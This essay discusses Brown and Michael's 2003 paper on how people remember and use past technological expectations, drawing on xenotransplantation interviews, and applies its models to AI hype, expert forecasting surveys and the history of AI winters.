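# Brown and Michael's "Retrospecting Prospects" and the Sociology of AI Expectations

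## Brown and Michael's 2003 paper and its study of animal-to-human transplants

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about a technology's future attract money, people and support in the present. It grew out of science and technology studies, in which social scientists examine how scientific knowledge and new devices come about. One of its early statements was *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), by Nik Brown of the University of York and Mike Michael of Goldsmiths College, London. Brown and Michael wanted to know how people remember the futures they once expected from a technology, and how they use those memories when they argue about the future now.

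Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, tissues or cells into people. In the early 1990s many surgeons and companies expected pig organs to reach patients fairly soon. By the early 2000s most of them no longer expected this, while hopes for embryonic stem cells were rising. The two sociologists could therefore ask the same people about both a promise that had disappointed and one that was still new.

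### Looking at the future instead of into it

Brown had already argued for studying predictions about technology rather than making them, as most writing on the future does. In *Contested Futures* (2000), Brown, Rappert and Webster described a move from "looking into" the future to "looking at" it. They contrasted their book with the British Medical Association's *Clinical Futures*, in which clinicians offered conjectures about diagnosis and treatment over the coming decades. Someone looking into the future wants to know whether those clinicians are right, while someone looking at it asks who is making the forecast, whom they need to convince, and what becomes of the rival forecasts. A researcher can answer those questions without waiting to see how things turn out. The editors also mention a *Newsweek* feature on the 21st century that listed pig hearts for transplant alongside self-driving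 cars. They objected that such lists make each advance seem inevitable, so that readers wonder only how fast it will come. They were not concerned with whether the hearts would ever arrive.

Forecasts deserve this attention because they are performative, meaning that they help to bring about, or to prevent, what they describe. A company that announces pig organs for patients within a few years is also asking investors for money, regulators for permission and patients' groups for support. If they agree, the organs become more likely to arrive. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, a companion article that draws on the same research, likened this to a story in which innovators, investors, regulators and consumers must all perform their parts if the plot is to succeed. British xenotransplantation is a grim example. In the mid to late 1990s, researchers carried out primate experiments that ranked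 among the most severe British law allowed. Very optimistic estimates of the future benefit to patients served as the justification, so the estimates affected what was done to the animals whether or not the benefit ever came.

An expectation can be performative without being self-fulfilling. Brown and Michael insist on separating how people represent a future from what happens afterwards, because animal tissue may not behave as the plan requires and the public may not be impressed.

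Brown and Michael built on *Promising technology* (1993), the doctoral thesis of the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente. He argued that promises turn into requirements, as a statement that something could be done becomes a demand that somebody do it. Van Lente traced this in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, where expectations set the agenda and protected the project, then in the community that formed around membrane technology, and in the worldwide race for high-definition television.

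Researchers had already studied the performative power of promises and the history of failed ones before 2003, and one of the four parts of *Contested Futures* was about "past futures". Brown and Michael added that the participants know this history too. Surgeons, regulators and company scientists can all name heralded technologies that came to nothing, and they draw on those examples when they judge the next one. Brown and Michael studied the participants' own accounts of this history. They also followed expectations over time, whereas earlier work had mostly examined the effects of promises at a given moment.

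Scholars in the field were also organising in these years. In 2002 they founded the Expectations Network, whose stated interests included the history of expectations. In one session of its June 2003 workshop in Utrecht, *Expectations in Science & Technology*, participants discussed whether cycles of hype and disappointment are a general phenomenon. Four people on the programme later wrote the editorial for a 2006 special issue of *Technology Analysis and Strategic Management*, the journal that had published Brown and Michael's paper. That editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), brought the approach together under a common name.

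### Remembering a future, and using the memory

The paper's subtitle contains its two technical terms. *Retrospecting prospects* means recalling how people once represented the future. *Prospecting retrospects* means using those memories now to support, discount or shape a claim about the future. A surgeon who recalls that colleagues once expected pig-heart transplants to become routine is retrospecting prospects. If the surgeon then concludes that stem-cell scientists should not be believed either, the surgeon is prospecting retrospects. The distinction is useful because two people can share a memory and draw opposite conclusions from it.

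These memories are poor evidence about the past. Brown and Michael say that people often redefine old expectations to fit how things turned out. People also attribute a success or failure to the properties of the technology and overlook everything else that mattered. Here Brown and Michael rely on J. Jasper Deuten and Arie Rip's study of how people narrate the creation of a product. In such accounts, people play down the organisational and material accidents on which the product once depended and give the finished product the central role.

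This is less of a defect for the sociologists than it would be for a historian. They follow the social theorist Barbara Adam in holding that people continually recreate both past and future in the present, so a recollection is evidence about the speaker's current position as well as about the events. But interviews can't reliably show how optimistic people were in 1992, which has to be learned from what they wrote at the time.

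Brown and Michael list three sources: secondary material going back two decades or more, in-depth interviews with people closely involved in xenotransplantation (in public and private research, policy and surgery), and focus groups with members of the public. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council funded the work. The interviewers encouraged people to reflect on how expectations had changed and to compare xenotransplantation with other fields, such as gene therapy and pharmacogenomics, the attempt to match drugs to patients' genes. They also offered interviewees a story in which a new technology is oversold, meets obstacles and disappoints, and gave them the chance to apply it to the newer fields.

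### Six speakers

The human immune system attacks an ordinary pig organ almost at once, a reaction known as hyperacute rejection. In the 1990s, hopes for transplants rested on using new methods of gene transfer to produce pigs whose tissues carried human genetic markers and might escape this attack. One leading British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. But there was also a worry that the more compatible the two species' tissues were, the more easily an animal disease might cross into the patient.

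Brown and Michael quote four people on that period, identified only by initials. DCO, a prominent researcher in commercial and public science, remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig heart at fifty. DCO attributed much of the funding to a drug company's interest in selling immunosuppressants. RQL, a renal surgeon with experience of the immunology, blamed a prominent scientist for raising hopes to "an unrealistic level" and a company for believing that scientist, but conceded that this was "being wise after the event". JHG, a commercial biotechnology researcher, gave the most technical account, saying that people had expected pig grafts to behave like human ones once they overcame hyperacute rejection, but then found further immune barriers.

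The fourth, a government regulator called KJD, recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner". KJD also gave the strongest evidence in the interviews for performativity, by describing how an expectation had determined who sat on the regulatory committee. The committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, because everybody assumed that the subject was whole organs. It therefore lacked the people best placed to judge another possibility, the use of animal cells to treat the brain.

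All four agree that the early hopes were excessive, but DCO's testimony shows how hard such recollections are to interpret. Brown and Michael introduce the extracts as the views of people looking back on expectations they "once held", yet DCO begins, "I've never really quite understood why people were so optimistic". DCO may have been a sceptic all along, or an enthusiast who has since forgotten it, which is the distortion Brown and Michael describe. A letter or grant application from the time could settle the matter, but they do not compare the recollection with any such document.

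The agreement does not extend to stem cells. SRT, who chaired a national kidney patients' organisation, reported that patients no longer expected xenotransplantation in the foreseeable future and thought stem-cell research had overtaken it. SRT presented this as the patients' perception ("That's their concept"). Growing an organ in an animal and then transplanting it sounded more complicated to them than taking human cells and growing those. They also doubted that politicians would ever have the nerve to allow xenotransplantation.

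RQL reached a similar conclusion from biology. Stem cell research was at an early stage, but RQL saw no reason to expect obstacles on the same scale and thought the field would move quite quickly. RQL called putting a pig kidney into a person "an unnatural thing to do" and thought stem cells did not go against nature in that way. RQL uses the past to differentiate the two technologies, accepting that the older one disappointed but arguing that the newer one differs in the respect that matters.

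JJC, a biotechnology researcher, had a leading role at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, where much of the interest in cloning began. JJC thought stem cells would run into the "same brick walls" in both efficacy and safety, and saw the likeness in how science is funded, since researchers need money and so "the pressure is to hype". Brown and Michael call this the discourse of "lesson learnt", which generalises a past disappointment into a lesson for a newer technology.

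These two arguments partly address different questions, since stem cells could be biologically easier than pig organs and still be oversold. But JJC also had a reply to the biological argument. Gene therapy had looked technically simple, a matter of putting genes into cells and getting them to work, and nobody could really do it. If JJC is right about that history, a young field's apparent simplicity is weak evidence that it will go smoothly. RQL's own memories support this point, since RQL admitted that many in the field, RQL included, had not foreseen the "long haul" with pig organs. JJC's generalising argument has a weakness too, because JJC chose the examples, most of them disappointing, and fields that go on to succeed also face pressure to exaggerate. That pressure is a reason to discount what promoters say, but it isn't evidence of how hard the biology will be.

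Brown and Michael treat both uses as performative. They argue that JJC's scepticism helps to keep stem-cell promoters from gaining the allies they need, and that RQL's distinction helps to make their field look viable. Such talk could plausibly have these effects, but the claim goes further than the evidence. Brown and Michael trace no grant, investment or policy decision to either statement, and both were made to sociologists in interviews, not to a funding panel.

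The evidence is thin in other ways. Brown and Michael call it a "small fieldwork snapshot". They do not say how many interviews or focus groups they held, and they quote only three people on stem cells. They quote nothing from the focus groups, though Brown's companion article quotes one with Parkinson's patients. In it, a man wished researchers would make no general announcement until 12 to 18 months before the public could use a treatment. Some of the disagreement may also come from the interviewer's questions. Before RQL spoke about stem cells, the interviewer remarked that the field seemed to be at the very beginning and not yet in the thick of its problems.

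Brown and Michael explain the split over stem cells partly by distance from the laboratory, and place RQL nearer to the users of research than to its producers. But Brown's companion article attributes RQL's recollection of the 1990s to a member of UKXIRA, the British body that oversaw xenotransplantation. RQL was apparently both a surgeon and a regulator, with research experience as well, so a different analyst could have put the same person in a different group.

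### JJC's "phase two"

JJC also said that the first phase of work on pig organs was on "a long slope out". A revival would need "a new set of people with some robust technologies", which was "not going to happen now". The field might come back later in a "phase two", by which JJC meant a second life for the field, not the second stage of a clinical trial. The British part of the first phase had ended abruptly. According to Brown, the drug company Novartis withdrew funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

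More than twenty years later, the second phase has begun, at least as clinical research. In November 2025 United Therapeutics, an American company, announced the first transplant in EXPAND, which it describes as the first clinical trial of xenotransplantation in end-stage kidney disease. Surgeons at NYU Langone Health in New York transplanted a kidney from a pig with ten gene edits. Six edits add human genes, and the other four switch off pig genes to reduce rejection and limit the organ's growth. United Therapeutics plans to enrol 50 people, according to Veeva's registry listing, and all of them will receive a pig kidney. The trial can therefore measure how long the organs last and how safe they are, but it has no comparison group of patients on dialysis.

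The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared a second company, eGenesis, to run a trial named RESTORE. The trial will enrol 33 patients aged 50 to 70 who are waiting for a human kidney, and eGenesis expects to start in the first quarter of 2027. The company has already supplied kidneys outside a formal trial, under rules that let seriously ill patients try experimental treatments. *“Encouraging” early data shared from first kidney xenotransplant patients*, in Renal Interventions, reports five such recipients since March 2024, three of whom had gone more than eight months without dialysis.

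The best-documented of these patients is Tim Andrews of New Hampshire, who received a pig kidney in January 2025. It lasted 271 days, compared with a previous record of 130 days for a gene-edited pig organ in a patient (Fortune, 2025). Another patient had passed Andrews's record by September 2026. The Associated Press, in *New Hampshire man resumes dialysis after record 271 days* (2025), reported that doctors removed the kidney on October 23 because its function was declining. Andrews went back on dialysis until he received a human kidney in January 2026. His doctors at Mass General Brigham have since published the case in *The Lancet* as a sign that pig kidneys could sustain patients while they wait for a human one. Kuta (2026), in *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive*, called it the first use of a pig kidney as a bridge to a human transplant.

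JJC's question therefore has a partial answer. New companies did come back with better-engineered pigs, and a kidney that works for nine months is hard to reconcile with RQL's suggestion that xenotransplantation goes against basic biology. JJC also predicted that few people would get transplants, which is still true, since the two trials together have room for 83. A transplant that serves as a bridge for some months is also much more modest than the pig heart at fifty that DCO remembered surgeons describing. The story of optimism turning to disappointment was a fair summary of xenotransplantation in 2003, but it now seems incomplete, and nobody yet knows whether xenotransplantation will become a routine treatment.

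Patients' organisations are again taking an interest in xenotransplantation and allying with its promoters. KJD saw British kidney associations push hard for it and then drop it once they learned of the hurdles. Now the National Kidney Foundation in the United States is preparing guides and podcasts for patients, which it describes in *Clinical Trials for Pig-to-Human Kidney Transplantation Are Here*. This is a different organisation in a different country, so it doesn't show that the British associations have changed their minds.

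Investment has also outpaced results, as it did in the 1990s. On October 20, 2026, United Therapeutics opened its third such plant, in Houston. Adkison (2026), in *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs*, reports that the plant will concentrate on commercial production if federal regulators approve the organs.

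## Why expectations differ between groups and change over time

Brown and Michael wanted to explain why JJC expected stem cells to disappoint just as pig organs had, while RQL did not. They worked towards an answer in four diagrams. The first shows an idea they criticise, and the other three relate people's expectations to how close they are to the research and how new the field is.

### From optimism to obstruction

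The first diagram shows the simplest version of the optimism-to-disappointment story, a line from optimism to obstruction. JJC reasoned this way, distrusting early hopes but assuming that every technology moves through the same stages in the same order.

Brown and Michael object that this reasoning is circular. People infer that stem-cell research is at an early stage from the high hopes for it, then explain the high hopes by saying that the research is at an early stage. Neither step uses any information about stem cells. A stage inferred from a promise can't help an investor decide how far to discount that promise.

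Judging the stage by something other than hopes, such as the number of trials researchers have completed, avoids this objection. JJC had some evidence of this kind, since people had already tried gene therapy and failed to make it work. The objection is therefore more damaging to the diagram than to JJC.

The best-known curve similar to this line is the hype cycle, on which the consultancy Gartner places new technologies. Expectations climb to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as people find productive uses. The line stops at the obstruction and so gives investors a reason to doubt, but the recovery in Gartner's curve gives them a reason to wait.

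The charge of circularity applies to most of the hype cycle too. An analyst puts a technology at the peak largely because people are excited about it, then cites that position as a reason to expect a fall. But nobody can tell a peak from a point halfway up until expectations have fallen or kept rising. The final stage is less open to the charge, because an analyst can count the firms that use a technology without asking what anyone expects of it.

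Other critics dispute the shape of the curve. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites researchers who regard it as a folk theory, and others who find it inaccurate, too simple and liable to mislead decision-makers. Borup and colleagues objected in 2006 that it is too linear and leaves out how technologies change as people use them. The French social scientist Pierre-Benoît Joly added that it makes disillusionment look natural, which gives people an excuse when they break their promises.

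Belsunces Gonçalves offers a different account of the excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. In this account, "deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check them now. Ordinary hype relies on a feeling that the opportunity is about to close, and it soon fades. Hype about AGI lasts longer because people have not agreed on what "general" means, what AGI would be for, when it would arrive or how it would make money. When one version of the promise disappoints, its promoters can offer another. This is much harder for promoters of a narrowly defined product such as insulin. Hype about AGI therefore has no fixed sequence of stages and remains "potentially reactivatable".

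This account avoids circular reasoning because it does not infer a technology's age from people's hopes. But reactivation also happens to technologies with a very definite purpose, such as xenotransplantation. Some promises about AGI can also be checked. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave even odds in 2011 of AGI by 2028. People may argue in 2028 about whether some system qualifies, but they will be able to say roughly how close Legg came. Deep hype is also a hard idea to test, because if hype can survive both success and failure, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

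### The certainty trough

Brown and Michael's second diagram shifts the focus from a technology's age to each person's distance from the research. They borrow this diagram, the certainty trough, from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who proposed it in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance. The horizontal axis shows a person's distance from the place where researchers produce the knowledge, and the vertical axis shows the person's uncertainty about it.

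Uncertainty is high among the producers of knowledge, who have seen how easily experiments go wrong. It is also high among outsiders and competitors, who may have moral, economic or political objections or prefer another technology. It is lowest among those in between, who use the knowledge without having seen how it was made. On this model, an immunologist and an animal-rights campaigner should both doubt the promise of pig organs, for different reasons, while a kidney patients' association should believe in it.

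Scientists made some of the boldest claims about pig organs in the 1990s, which is an obvious counterexample. Brown and Michael reply that a scientist who knows, as a researcher, what might go wrong can also be an entrepreneur who uses the research to attract investors, and in that role belongs with the users. The scientist may switch between caution and certainty without feeling any contradiction. Entrepreneurs also have a financial reason to sound certain, because they gain at once when a share price rises and can move to another field when it falls. Investors, patients and public bodies usually suffer the consequences of the failure.

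This proviso is plausible, but it could make the model impossible to disprove, because an analyst could classify scientists as researchers when they express doubt and as entrepreneurs when they express confidence. Brown and Michael did not test the idea by assigning the roles beforehand, perhaps by audience, and then comparing what the same person tells each audience.

Brown and Michael also blur uncertainty with pessimism. MacKenzie's model concerns how sure people are, but the interviews are mostly about how hopeful they are. JJC, the main example of a cautious producer, was pessimistic about stem cells but fairly confident in that view, saying of their coming troubles that "you can predict it". RQL was hopeful but somewhat tentative, hedging with the words "insofar as one can anticipate". This is almost the reverse of what the certainty trough predicts.

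The third diagram adds time. As users learn about the problems, fewer of them remain certain, and the trough narrows. The kidney associations that stopped campaigning for xenotransplantation are the clearest case. The evidence for the narrowing comes mainly from people's unreliable memories of how hopeful everyone used to be. Brown and Michael also drew the diagram for a technology that was disappointing its supporters, and users of a technology that exceeds their expectations might well become more confident with time.

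### Where the boldest promises appear

The horizontal axis of Brown and Michael's last diagram shows activities, and the vertical axis shows networks, meaning the relationships among researchers, companies, regulators and users. Both axes run from established to emerging. Conventional treatments sit at the bottom left because their activities and networks are established. Xenotransplantation and stem cells sat at the top right in 2003 because they required both new techniques and new organisations.

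Brown and Michael expect the most radical promises at the top right, where people have no settled partners and must recruit them. Talk of a revolution attracts more allies than talk of a small improvement. People at the bottom left have a network to protect, and they deal with the future through planning and administration.

The two remaining corners cover mixed cases. Established organisations may take up a new activity (bottom right), or a technology that is familiar in one sector may force people in another to form new relationships (top left). A single technology can also be in two places at once. For example, gene therapy was still an uncertain cure (top right) when established research groups were already using some of its methods.

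Brown and Michael did not apply this diagram to AI, and the placements below are only one way to do so. AGI belongs at the top right. The technical work is new, and so are many of the relationships between the laboratories, their investors and governments. The promises are as radical as one would expect from that position. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, one by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and one by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei's essay imagines the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.

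Barkett finds the same rhetorical moves in both essays, despite their different styles. For example, both men disclaim the authority of a prophet and then prophesy, so each essay combines a researcher's caution with an entrepreneur's certainty. Barkett infers that the promises reflect the position of the two firms as well as the personalities of their leaders, which is close to Brown and Michael's view. But both firms occupy the same position on the diagram, so showing that position makes the difference would also require reading what executives in established industries write.

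Generative AI in office work belongs nearer the bottom right, because the activity is new but many employers buy it from software suppliers they already deal with. Driverless ride-hailing is harder to place, because its position depends on whose activity is considered, and the diagram includes no rule for choosing. For a passenger, the activity is an ordinary taxi ride and only the network has changed, with a software operator replacing the driver, which puts it at the top left. For an engineer, the activity is new as well, which puts it at the top right.

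The reasoning can become circular here too. Brown and Michael write that radical talk about the future is "indicative" of new networks and activities. An analyst who uses that talk to decide which networks and activities are new can't then use their newness to explain the talk. The analyst would need separate evidence that they are new, such as contracts and regulations.

### Do the people who build AI doubt it more?

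In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen objected to the certainty trough, based on interviews with climate modellers and observation of their work. She found that the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at recognising the shortcomings of their own models. People who spend years building a simulation can become attached to it, and their careers may depend on it. Lahsen also questioned the division into producers and users. Different groups build different parts of a climate model, so a specialist in one part has to take much of the rest on trust.

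Either pattern could hold in AI. Laboratory staff might be the most doubtful, because they see the failures, or the most confident, because they have committed themselves to the technology. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. The 339 experts surveyed were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, answered the same questions.

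The four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of groups on 68 forecasts of AI's progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. Many of the forecasts were low or high estimates rather than central ones, so a group that was much less certain than the others would probably have given noticeably different answers. The result supports neither MacKenzie's pattern nor Lahsen's.

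But it is weak evidence about the leading laboratories. Only 20 of the industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the laboratory staff who answered, but this can't show what the staff who didn't answer think.

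The gap between the panel and the heads of the laboratories is much larger. Amodei said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", while most of the panel expected slower progress. This fits the proviso about entrepreneurs, since Amodei was speaking in public and the panellists were answering a survey that offered prizes for accuracy. But Amodei and the panellists may just disagree. Nobody has compared an executive's public forecast with their own answers to such a survey.

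One widely quoted number in this comparison is misleading. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the experts had instead been asked what percentage of panellists would choose the word "rapid" in 2030. An expert who sees a 40% chance of rapid progress, and believes that the whole panel would recognise it, would think the most likely share of votes is close to zero. The researchers have since corrected the wording.

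### Speed, confidence and optimism

People who forecast that AI will advance quickly may differ in how sure they are and in whether they welcome it. The panel's answers can be used to separate the forecast, the confidence behind it and the forecaster's attitude to it. The panel took another survey in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The first two rows of the table come from Murphy and colleagues and the last two from the later survey. Every row except the last shows each group's median forecast.

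| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Respondents who expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

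The public generally expects slower progress than the experts do. The superforecasters are the most cautious group about driverless cars and the most hopeful about drugs, so a single scale from sceptic to enthusiast would hide how their expectations vary by topic.

Confidence is harder to measure. Murphy and colleagues calculate that individuals' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation in the experts' forecasts, but only 37% in the public's. The lower figure could mean that the public is more certain, as users are in MacKenzie's model, or that members of the public disagree more with one another. On driverless cars, the middle half of the typical expert's forecast ran from 8% to 35%, and that of the typical member of the public from 5% to 20%. In both cases the top of the range is about four times the bottom, so on this question neither group was clearly more confident in proportion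 to its forecast. Most members of the public are also not "users" in MacKenzie's sense, since they have no commitment to the success of AI.

A single forecast date for AGI can leave out a lot of uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of a date by 2050 gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though combining medians this way is only a rough guide. Another forecaster could give 2032 as the most likely date and be just as uncertain.

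Confidence can also change while the predicted date stays the same. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a group of AI forecasters reported that their predicted dates had hardly changed but that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident".

People can also expect a technology to be powerful without expecting it to be good. Most experts in the 2026 survey thought AI would benefit the United States overall, but 68.4% of them also thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. A similar share of the public (66.7%) agreed, although the public expected slower progress.

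Expectations of AI have risen recently, whereas Brown and Michael recorded fading hopes. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters, who mostly judge AI rather than build it, moved the most, and their gap with the experts halved. Evidently, people's hopes for a technology do not always fall as they become more familiar with it.

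So far, the evidence supports the people who expected more. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median member of the public said 3 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. One early result does not discredit a forecast, but AI researchers have underestimated their field's near-term progress before. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, those surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Lahsen's climate modellers sometimes made the opposite mistake and thought too highly of what they had built.

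## How AI's past promises are remembered, and what the records show

The usual history of AI has two booms, each followed by an "AI winter" in which funding and confidence collapsed. Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) gives a typical version. In the late 1950s AI's founders promised machines that would soon rival the human mind, and the US military paid for much of the research. The machines did not appear, and the funding collapsed in the early 1970s. The field recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, but these disappointed as well. Wikipedia's article *AI winter* (archived 2014) dates the two winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives much the same account.

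People who tell this story are retrospecting prospects, as Brown and Michael's interviewees were. Those interviewees were recalling events they had taken part in about ten years earlier, but most people who now describe AI's early decades learned about them from someone else. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) combines 16 published charts of AI's "summers" and "winters" by converting each to a scale from +10 to −10. All but one of the charts date from 2017 or later. The result is a good summary of how people picture the history today, but poor evidence about 1974, because the people who drew the charts may have copied one another.

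### Famous forecasts in context

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original forecasts on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker that wanted to know whether past failures were a reason to discount new predictions. He concluded that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate what the best-known forecasts of those years promised.

The most extravagant of these promises appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). He quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of AI's founders, as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it. Darrach also described watching the robot find a ramp and push a block off a platform, but Bert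 Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach got the robot's name wrong (it was Shakey) and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed the robot could explore the moon for months, but according to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, it could barely get down a straight corridor.

These errors give good reason to distrust the quotation, but Minsky's own account of his beliefs in 1970 depends on memory too. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying this dates from 1981. In 1967, Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. So he was an optimist, as people who cite *Life* claim, but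 the number of years they quote is probably wrong.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in context, he was predicting how people and machines would divide work. He expected people to keep jobs that involve rough surroundings, face-to-face service or some kinds of unfamiliar problem. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machines.

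The context changes Simon's forecast about jobs, since he did not expect machines to put everyone out of work, but it does much less to soften his forecast about machines. Simon argued from comparative advantage, the principle that people and machines each do what they are relatively best at. Even if machines are better at everything, people can keep the jobs in which the machines' lead is smallest. Simon also made a plainer forecast that year, which the historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in *Communications of the ACM*. Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to replace people in every function of an organisation, which proved wrong even on a charitable reading.

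In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when such machines would bring about an explosion in science. By 1970 his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" was 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given in 1962.

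Many people doubted the predictions at the time. Garvey recounts that the mathematician Richard Bellman called those made in 1957 magnificent but "not scientific writing". When McCarthy and Minsky made their case at a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories asked, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

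Muehlhauser points out that most early publications on AI contain no forecast of how fast the field would advance, and that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to publish a date. Only five of the 65 published forecasts he sorted came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971, which is thin evidence for a whole field's reputation for wild optimism.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

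A survey is a better guide to general opinion, and Muehlhauser knows of only one from before 2005. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence were asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Donald Michie, who led the AI laboratory at Edinburgh, published the results. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of people and counts the years from 1972.

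| Expected wait | Share | People | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 18 | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 21 | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | 28 | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 respondents. With that total, each row would have one or two fewer people.

About three-quarters of the respondents expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years, and the largest group expected them to take more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and longer, so even the most optimistic group was probably less hopeful than the *Life* article. The minority who expected such machines by 1992, about 18 people, were wrong.

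AI Impacts puts the median answer in the 1972 survey at fifty years. The survey seems to have offered only five options, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up. Even so, the typical respondent expected a longer wait than experts do now. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey implies that experts' even-odds date for AGI falls between 2050 and 2065, or 24 to 39 years away. The comparison is rough because the two surveys define the goal differently, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that computer scientists used to be naively optimistic and have since learned caution.

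The survey has serious gaps. Michie reported little about the method, and it is unclear who ran the poll or how they chose the respondents. The pollsters do not seem to have asked how confident people were. By 1972 researchers had also suffered some disappointments, so a survey in 1960 might have found more optimism. In 1966, for example, an official committee found no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government then cancelled its funding for such projects. The 1972 results are good evidence against the claim that the whole field still expected human-level machines within a few years just before the supposed first winter, but they don't show what it had expected a decade earlier.

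### Was there a first AI winter?

In the usual story, a British report helped bring on the first AI winter. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university science in Britain, asked the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review AI. The SIGART Newsletter (1973), the bulletin of the AI group in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), reprinted articles about the report from *Science* and *The Times*. Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer-based study of the nervous system, and building robots, which he saw as a makeshift bridge between the other two. He was cautiously hopeful about the first two but thought robots had poor prospects. AI researchers replied that the categories were arbitrary and that robots were tools for studying intelligence, not their main goal. They also noted that Lighthill was an outsider who had spent two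 months on the survey.

Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the largest AI centre in Britain, was certainly in trouble. The council had not renewed its main grant, and by June 1973 the robotics team was living "from hand to mouth" on money from continental Europe. It is less clear that Lighthill's report was the cause. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing support from Michie. The council's chairman, Sir Brian Flowers, gave a more innocent reason, that he could not assemble a dispassionate group of experts. If Haigh is right, the council decided to cut the money before it commissioned the report that people usually blame for the cut.

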